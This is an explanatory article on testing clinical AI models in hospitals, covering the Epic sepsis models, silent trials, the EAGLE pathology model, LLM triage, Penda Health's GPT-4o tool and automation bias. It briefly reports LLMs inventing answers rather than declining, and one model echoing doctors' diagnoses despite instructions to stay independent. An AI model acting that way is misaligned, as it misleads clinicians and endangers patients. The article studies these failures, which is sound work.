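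NOHARM, developed by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, is more independent of the companies. It uses 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. For each case, physicians rated many possible tests, drugs and other actions as helpful or harmful, 12,747 ratings in all, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. Safety scores, which measure how well a model avoids harm, ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%. Completeness, the share of highly appropriate actions that a model recommended, ranged from 28.2% to 67.1%. Safety correlated only moderately with scores on existing tests, at about 0.6, so those tests accounted for less than half of the differences in safety between models. The model also receives each case as a summary that a doctor wrote for a specialist.

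The most realistic comparison with doctors appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared an LLM with hundreds of clinicians, partly on emergency-room triage decisions made from real patient data. The LLM outperformed the physicians across a wide range of reasoning tasks, according to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*. This is much stronger evidence than a licensing exam score because the records were as messy as those in ordinary care. However, the LLM's decisions did not affect anyone's treatment, and the researchers recommended prospective trials.

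## Testing a model on a hospital's own patients before use

A model's published scores come from other hospitals' patients, so a hospital should test the model on its own patients before using it. It can do this without affecting anyone's care. A retrospective test runs the model on past records, where the hospital already knows the outcomes. A silent trial runs it on current patients but hides the output from the staff treating them.

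### Past records, split by date

A hospital that trains or fine-tunes a model on its own records should test it on later patients, for example by training on records from 2022 to 2024 and testing on records from 2025. If it splits the records at random instead, some training patients will have arrived after some test patients. The model can then learn about a new drug or coding rule earlier than it could have in practice, and its score will be higher than the hospital can expect next year. A hospital that uses an LLM without local training does not need to split its records by date.

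The software also must reconstruct what staff knew at the time of each prediction. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:10. If the database stores only the time of the draw, a retrospective test will give that result to a model making a prediction at 8:30. A silent trial exposes the leak because the result is not yet available at 8:30.

A retrospective test can cover years of patients in a few days, including rare conditions that might produce only a handful of cases during a silent trial. It can also show early that the hospital's mix of patients differs enough from the developer's to reduce the model's accuracy.

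### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of a model performing worse in a local test than its vendor reported is the first Epic Sepsis Model, a regression model rather than a foundation model. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flags were right, and it missed 67% of the stays with sepsis.

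Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference to Epic's labels. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Splitting the records by date would not have revealed this. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

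The Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

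The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, uses gradient boosting and is retrained on each hospital's records. It scores sepsis risk from 0 to 100. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
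|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the table somewhat overstates the model's performance. In a patient's first hour, its scores are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count yet. This removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory would get no usable warning for such patients.

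### Prevalence and sample size

Suppose a vendor reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity from a test in which 20% of patients had the condition, and a hospital then uses the model on a population in which 2% have it. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients in each setting.

| | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 2,000 |
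| Correct flags | 180 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 980 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 69% |

Staff in the first setting would check more than six patients to find one who is ill, and might start to ignore the flags.

A hospital also needs enough cases to measure sensitivity at all. To estimate a sensitivity *S* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, it needs about this many patients who have the condition:

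n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 patients with the condition. At 2% prevalence, the hospital has to test about 6,900 patients to find them. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number to about 27,700. Specificity is much easier to estimate because most patients don't have the condition, and the same 6,900 patients would give it to within about 0.7 points. A trial that measures whether patients do better usually needs far more people than either calculation gives.

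### Calibration and thresholds

To check calibration, the hospital sorts its test patients into groups by predicted risk, often ten of them, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who developed the condition. A common correction works on the log-odds of the risk, which are ln(p / (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital fits *a* and *b* to its own patients. A negative *a* lowers every predicted risk, which helps when the condition is rarer at the hospital than in the training data. A *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. With *b* at 1 and *a* at −0.81, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 10%, and 50% becomes 31%.

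Comet and similar models estimate risks from simulated futures, and these estimates need the same check. Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care and his co-authors warn that how often an event occurs in the simulations may not match how often it occurs in real patients, so doctors who trust the estimates could overtreat some people and miss others (Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare hasn't reached its 'MedGPT moment'*).

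Once the risks are well calibrated, the hospital can calculate the threshold from the benefit *B* of flagging a sick patient and the harm *H* of flagging a healthy one. A flag is worthwhile when the risk is above H / (H + B). For example, if catching sepsis early does 19 times as much good as a needless check does harm, staff should check everyone with a risk above 5%. Many hospitals instead choose a threshold that meets a target sensitivity or limits alarms to a number their nurses can handle.

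A threshold from another hospital may not work. Emory caught 60% of its sepsis cases with a threshold of 37 on Epic's second model, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. A hospital should also choose its threshold on one set of patients and test it on another, because the threshold that works best on one set usually does a little worse on other patients.

### Seven LLMs and 39,375 emergency patients

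A retrospective test of an LLM can be very large because the model needs no further training. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the records of 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital's emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Each LLM received the patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs staff had recorded, and had to assign one of five levels of urgency, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient needed admission. Nedos and colleagues compared the answers with the decisions of the 25 physicians who had seen the patients.

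They measured agreement on urgency with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so an answer two levels away from the physician's counts four times as much as an answer one level away.

| LLM | Unusable answers | Same urgency level as the physician | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 9.6% | 59.4% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 43.6% | 0.465 |
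| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8% | 48.0% | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.6% | 36.7% | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 7.1% | 34.2% | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2.1% | 39.5% | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 3.8% | 40.1% | 0.176 |

DeepSeek had the best agreement, but the kappa leaves out 3,794 patients for whom it gave unusable answers, which were in the wrong format or named a clinic that did not exist. An exam score would not have revealed this problem, which a hospital would have to solve before connecting the LLM to its software.

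All seven models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians did, but they differed on admission. Claude identified about 75% of the patients physicians admitted and about 76% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, which is dangerous in an emergency department. Claude was the best at choosing a clinic. It did well with eye patients and with ear, nose and throat patients, but very poorly with those who belonged in the shock room, where staff treat the most critically ill.

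These results are less favourable than those of the Boston study in *Science*, where an LLM outperformed physicians, partly on triage decisions. But the Greek team used the physicians' decisions as the correct answers, so no LLM could have beaten them. The study did not follow the patients to find out who was right or measure how often two physicians would have agreed. The physicians could also see the patients and measure vital signs that they did not write down. All seven LLMs received the same prompt, and their developers have since released better models.

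### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the team freezes the model, connects it to the hospital's live systems and stores the predictions where clinicians cannot see them. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long a child will stay in hospital. They ran it on all 1,052 admissions to three heart services from January to June 2024 and checked its accuracy each month (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*).

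Hiding a model's output from doctors during a test also keeps it from changing the recorded outcomes. Epic's second sepsis model was already sending alerts when Wong and colleagues tested it. A doctor who ordered cultures and antibiotics because of an alert could make a patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the model would appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated its measured accuracy. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts.

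A silent trial also tests the workflow around the model. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that can occur on live data: the software may overlook an eligible patient, a slide may be missing, a computing job may fail, or the result may arrive too late to be useful. A retrospective test on a curated research dataset does not reveal these faults.

Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto trained a model on ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*).

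The new patients were younger and more of them had a problem on the right side, so the team gave the model each patient's age and which side the kidney was on. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new data included, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A retrospective test split by date would probably also have missed the fault, because the original images were all JPEGs.

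### A silent trial of a pathology foundation model

EAGLE is a foundation model fine-tuned to predict from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines the choice of drug. Many hospitals do a rapid genetic test for this mutation, but the test uses up tissue that they also need for full sequencing. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed doing the rapid test only for patients whose EAGLE score falls between two cut-offs. A score below the lower cut-off counts as negative, and a score above the upper cut-off counts as positive.

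The team built EAGLE by fine-tuning Prov-GigaPath, an open pathology model, on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It then tested EAGLE retrospectively on 765 more recent slides from the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.896 for samples from the original tumour but 0.760 for metastases, so the team limited the silent trial's analysis to original tumours. It also used the 765 slides to set three pairs of cut-offs. In the silent trial, from May to August 2024, EAGLE ran on new patients' samples as they arrived. Its AUROC was 0.890 on the 197 samples that qualified.

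The table compares the retrospective test with the silent trial. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, and for the rapid test alone it was 95.4%.

| Cut-offs | Rapid tests avoided, retrospective | Rapid tests avoided, silent trial | Negative predictive value, silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 25% | 18% | 97.1% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 39% | 37% | 97.0% |
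| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% | 43% | 96.3% |

The cut-offs carried over well, though the strictest pair saved fewer tests than the team had expected. EAGLE's result was ready a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the sample, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for full sequencing. The trial did not change any patient's treatment. It took place in the hospital that had supplied the training data, so it was not an external validation. With 197 samples, the last figure in the table could plausibly be anywhere from 93.0% to 99.2%.

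An outside test of EAGLE shows that its results depend heavily on the cut-offs. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, ran EAGLE on past slides from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. With cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.95, EAGLE would have avoided 57% of rapid tests, but EAGLE and the rapid test together would have found only 84% of the mutations, whereas the rapid test alone had found 92% in New York.

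Silent trials of EAGLE have since run at three institutions on STEP, software that Campanella and Croken's team built to manage such trials. The STEP paper describes the software but gives no accuracy figures for the trials. It cites a review that found only 75 silent evaluations of medical AI, in 16 countries. CANAIRI, an international project, is writing guidance for silent trials, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool (University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

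### Subgroups

Good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some patients, and measuring accuracy in each group takes as many cases as measuring it for the whole hospital. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 2% of the group has the condition, a hospital has to test about 138,000 patients to find 138 cases in that group. Comparing two groups takes even more cases, about 200 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one and 80% in the other.

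A model's sensitivity can look deceptively high in a small subgroup. In Toronto's second silent trial, the kidney model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, a sensitivity of 100% with a reported 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The interval probably came from resampling those six cases, which always gives 100% because the model missed none of them. Kwong and colleagues took the high sensitivity in every subgroup as support for the model's safety, but an exact calculation puts the lower limit for girls at about 54%.

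At Dana-Farber, EAGLE's AUROC was 0.83 for all 1,759 patients but 0.68 for Asian patients, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.78. It was also low for samples from the lining of the lung (0.66). EGFR mutations were much more common among the Asian patients, but the gap for these patients remained when Rakaee and colleagues compared groups with the same share of mutations. Only 60 Asian patients had a mutation, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The New York silent trial had only 197 samples, so it had little chance of detecting the gap.

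Wong and colleagues found no sign that Epic's second sepsis model was less accurate for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. But their 227,091 visits and stays across the four health systems included only 198 cases of sepsis among Asian patients. One hospital could not check a group that small by itself, so hospitals need to share results by subgroup even if they cannot share records.

### Grading free text

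An LLM that writes summaries has no simple measure of sensitivity, so reviewers compare each statement in a sample of its output with the patient's record. They usually look for omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the record, and then grade each error by the harm it could do.

In Stanford (2026), physicians reviewed 100 hospital discharge summaries drafted by an AI system and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They saw no potential for harm in 88 ratings, mild potential in 21 and moderate potential in one. There were more ratings than summaries, probably because some summaries had more than one rating. The summary rated moderate recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had finished the treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent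 reviewers later judged that this summary posed no risk, so physicians can disagree about severity.

Grading errors by severity shows differences that a simple count would miss. Reviewers at a hospital in Japan found 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted rehabilitation summaries. They graded 10 as "major", meaning that the error affects diagnosis or management, and the rest as "minor" (*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*). Five of the six outright fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context.

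Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of these summaries. The rates differ partly because some studies count invented statements and others count summaries that contain them. For example, if 100 summaries have 40 statements each, and 10 of the summaries contain a total of 20 invented statements, the rate is 0.5% of statements or 10% of summaries.

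Test results also depend on what counts as a hallucination. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, an LLM summarized a call about a confused patient with a history of cirrhosis. The summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, which nobody had mentioned on the call. The reviewers counted this as a hallucination, although it was a reasonable inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that such inferences are not fabrications and that strict counting rules ignore the difference. But a doctor who reads the summary may take an inference for a confirmed diagnosis, so a hospital should count inferences separately. In the study of phone calls, the LLM also made plainly dangerous errors, several times recording a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready.

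LLMs also tend to guess rather than decline to answer, as the leading models did on the RadLE 2.0 radiology test. A hospital can measure this on its own records by asking the LLM questions whose answers are not in the chart, such as what a scan showed when the patient never had one, and counting how often it makes up an answer.

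## What changes when clinicians use the model

Once a silent trial ends and clinicians can see the model's output, the result also depends on how often they consult the model and what they do with its advice.

Suppose a clinician gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 85 right. The model is right on 20 cases that the clinician gets wrong, and the clinician is right on 5 that the model gets wrong. Always following the model would give 85 correct answers, and always knowing which of the two to believe would give 90. A real clinician might accept half of the 20 good corrections and 3 of the 5 bad ones, and end up with 77. In general:

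assisted accuracy = c + u × (g × G − b × B)

Here *c* is the clinician's own accuracy and *u* is the share of cases in which the clinician consults the model. *G* is the share of cases that only the model gets right, and *g* is how often the clinician accepts its advice in those cases. *B* is the share that only the clinician gets right, and *b* is how often the clinician abandons the right answer in those cases because of the model's advice. Better models raise *G* and lower *B*, but testing the model alone does not measure *u*, *g* or *b*.

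### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. In early 2024, Penda added a button to its record software that sent the de-identified notes of a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the model's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which staff had used the button.

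GPT-4o's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, and the reviewers found hallucinations in 3.4%. Some of these came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

| Finding | Visits | Effect on the final notes |
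|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient | 547 (37%) | Clinicians reduced or removed the risk in 118 |
| GPT-4o gave harmful advice | 115 (7.8%) | Clinicians kept all or part of the advice in 67 |

Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of visits. In 362 visits, GPT-4o gave helpful advice about a risky plan, but the clinician went ahead with it. There were improvements in 118 visits (8.0%). The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all of them, but the detailed results show full removal in 67 and partial removal in 51.

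Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). This comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. The team audited the harmful advice that reviewers had rated as a major concern and found that most of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by keeping the existing plan, but has to change the plan to follow good advice. The endorsement still does harm if it stops the clinician from reconsidering the treatment.

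Follow-up found that none of the harmful advice led to a bad outcome for a patient, but with only 67 such visits, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4%. The study also had no comparison group of visits without the tool, and staff may have used it more for difficult cases. A later randomised trial in the same clinics addresses this.

### How often staff use the tool

In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) counted how often Penda's staff used the button and interviewed 42 of them. Use rose from 4% of visits in February 2024 to 47% eight months later. Seven staff said they had been sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought the tool might replace them. Training sessions and support from colleagues helped change their minds.

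Staff gave several reasons for not using or trusting the tool. Some consulted it only when a case seemed difficult, so an overconfident clinician will not consult it. It sometimes suggested drugs that Kenyan pharmacies do not stock or tests that the clinics do not do, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Nine staff thought it lengthened consultations, but 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague.

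Staff also preferred short answers, choosing the one-paragraph summary in 61% of uses and the long version in 15%. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed only the long version, so their results may not hold for the advice that staff usually read.

Clinicians' ratings were a poor measure of the tool's influence. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but the notes did not change in most of the visits that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed.

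*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes an early-stage evaluation of Shaked, a system built on several LLMs, in an emergency department. The department integrated it safely, but doctors' use fell steadily over the four-week pilot.

Four weeks is a short time to judge by. In Kenya, the number of visits with the tool also fell, from 3,568 in March 2024 to 3,164 in April, before reaching 20,085 in September. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, now uses a system called Shaked. Its developers say it has cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. These claims are about speed and do not show whether doctors make better decisions with it.

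### Experiments on written cases

Researchers can measure a tool's effect on decisions more precisely by giving doctors the same written cases and randomly assigning who gets an LLM. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for those with an LLM and 74% for those without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored far higher than either group, so the doctors were not using it well.

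*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a clearer benefit. From November 2023 to April 2024, 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases based on real patients, receiving new information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 out of 100, and those using only conventional resources, such as UpToDate and Google, averaged 35.7. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

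The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. The scoring favoured longer answers because it gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones. After adjustment for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. A separate check for harm found little difference, with potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians give their own analysis of a case before or after seeing the AI's. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse the case, compare its answer with the physician's, and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own first.

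Doctors averaged 85% when they used the AI first, 82% when they used it second, and 75% without it. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. When the AI came second, doctors' scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

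Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial and attribute the better result to their instructions. Experience with generative AI may also have helped, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in this one. The "no AI" score came from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, so their improvement includes any gain from a second look at the case.

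In a trial called ALLIANCE, physicians' second attempts at diagnosis improved about as much with their usual resources as with Prof. Valmed, an LLM product with the European certification required for medical devices. The 82 physicians, from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, first tried to diagnose three rare rheumatic diseases unaided, then tried again with either the software or their usual resources. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

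Doctors who used Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those who didn't, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The confidence of doctors using the software averaged 57%, well above their accuracy, but the doctors without it were overconfident too. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so it could add little to what doctors found on their own.

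In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues' *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, students with an LLM named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it, but they spent 505 seconds per case instead of 287. They also did better than the LLM alone, which is rare in experiments of this kind.

| Trial | Without LLM | With LLM | LLM alone |
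|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 92 physicians, management | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| 70 physicians, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| 82 physicians, rare rheumatic diseases | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 68 students, rheumatic diseases | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |

The scores use different scales, so only scores in the same row can be compared. The students had the most to gain because they started with the least knowledge. The physicians in ALLIANCE gained nothing because the software was no better than their usual resources.

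*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled 15 such studies with 498 physicians. Their 2026 update covers 42 studies, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). The average gain hardly changed, from a Hedges' g of 0.20 to 0.22. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A gain of 0.22 would move a doctor from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The 6.5 points in the trial of management decisions correspond to a g of about 0.4. The benefit varied widely between specialties and models, and most of the studies were preprints or used simulated settings.

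The models in the three GPT-4 trials and the GPT-4o that Penda used are now several generations old. Newer models are right more often, which should increase the benefit. But doctors may check a more reliable model's answers less carefully, so its few remaining errors could be more likely to go unnoticed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Researchers measure the first kind by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice.

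In the clearest experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists scored correctly.

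| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because the correct suggestions had raised the scores in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare wrong advice with no advice, and wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and a product with fewer errors would mislead radiologists less often overall.

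A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the same effect with an LLM. Some doctors received error-free advice and others received advice with errors, and all could choose whether to use it. According to Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, the trial planned for 44 participants and required all of them to have completed a course on using ChatGPT or a similar LLM. The doctors still showed significant automation bias, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports, so a single course on LLMs is not enough protection.

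LLMs can also defer to doctors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had received the doctor's answer first, despite instructions to ignore it, compared with 3% when it had not. The sample had only 29 cases for each order, but the gap is very large. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may mostly get agreement.

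### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool for long enough may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where some clinics use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

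The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The AI was also a narrow image detector that ran throughout the procedure, whereas a doctor who consults an LLM about an occasional difficult case gets much more practice working without help.

There is much less evidence about LLMs. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites viewpoint and survey papers warning that trainees may accept an answer too early, and experimental evidence that an LLM can improve immediate performance while encouraging overtrust. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence in Kenya and found little research on what happens when a clinic withdraws such a tool. Eight of their interviewees said they learned from the tool's advice, so it may also build skill. To find out whether using an LLM creates dependence or builds skill, researchers would need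 to take it away after months of use and compare its former users with clinicians who had never had it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing doctors a model's reasoning so that they can spot mistakes may not reduce automation bias. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this with doctors who first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer, and finally saw its reasoning. When the LLM's answer was biased, the doctors often did not improve or got worse, even though they tended to rate the biased answers as poor. Seeing the reasoning did not help. The study's estimates are extremely imprecise, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

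Another common proposal is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's. Everett and colleagues' results do not support this as a way to raise accuracy, since doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well. But the AI in their trial was usually right, and committing first might still help when the AI is wrong, which the trial did not test separately. It would also be simple to withhold the doctor's answer from the model until it has given its own, which would address the model's tendency to agree with the doctor.

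*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, began in January 2026 with a planned 50 participants. It tests whether doctors accept fewer of ChatGPT-5.1's errors if they first learn how accurate it is and then see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if it shows low confidence when the model is wrong, but on the RadLE 2.0 radiology test the leading models gave many wrong answers with high confidence.

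Obong'o and colleagues recommend that tools not rely on clinicians pressing a button to get advice, because overconfident clinicians do not press it. Penda redesigned the second version of its tool accordingly. This raises *u* in the formula above and so increases exposure to both the model's errors and its good advice.

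## Randomised trials that measure patient outcomes

Experiments on written cases can show that doctors make better decisions with a model, but they can't measure effects on patients' health. Studies in working clinics include patients, but clinicians may consult a model more often in difficult cases, as Penda's staff may have done. Those patients would probably do worse with or without the model.

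Comparing patient outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model cannot by itself show whether the model caused any change. Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in March, and the share of sepsis patients who die falls from 20% to 17%. The alert may have saved lives, or the flu season may have ended. The alert may also have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if nobody's treatment has changed.

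In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random. The two groups differ only by chance in age, illness and everything else, including things that nobody recorded, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. A trial also tests whether using the tool improves patients' outcomes, because even good advice makes no difference if the clinician ignores it or the patient would have recovered anyway.

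### Choices in the design

Researchers can randomise individual patients when the tool gives the patient something directly, such as a letter in plain language. This works badly when the tool advises clinicians, because they learn from the advice and may treat the next patient differently even with the tool switched off. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning all of a clinician's patients, or a whole clinic, to the same arm.

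Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less information than a patient of someone else would. The design effect is the factor by which a trial must grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike patients in the same cluster are. Researchers who ran a 2025 trial in Penda's clinics planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.006. Randomising the 16 clinics instead would have meant almost 600 patients per cluster and, with the same *ρ*, a design effect above 4.

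The comparison arm determines what a trial can show. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool needs a trial that compares it with usual care. Usual care is changing because many clinicians now consult LLMs on their own. A trial that lets them do so measures only what the new tool adds to that use. A trial that only compares two versions of a tool cannot show that either is better than using neither.

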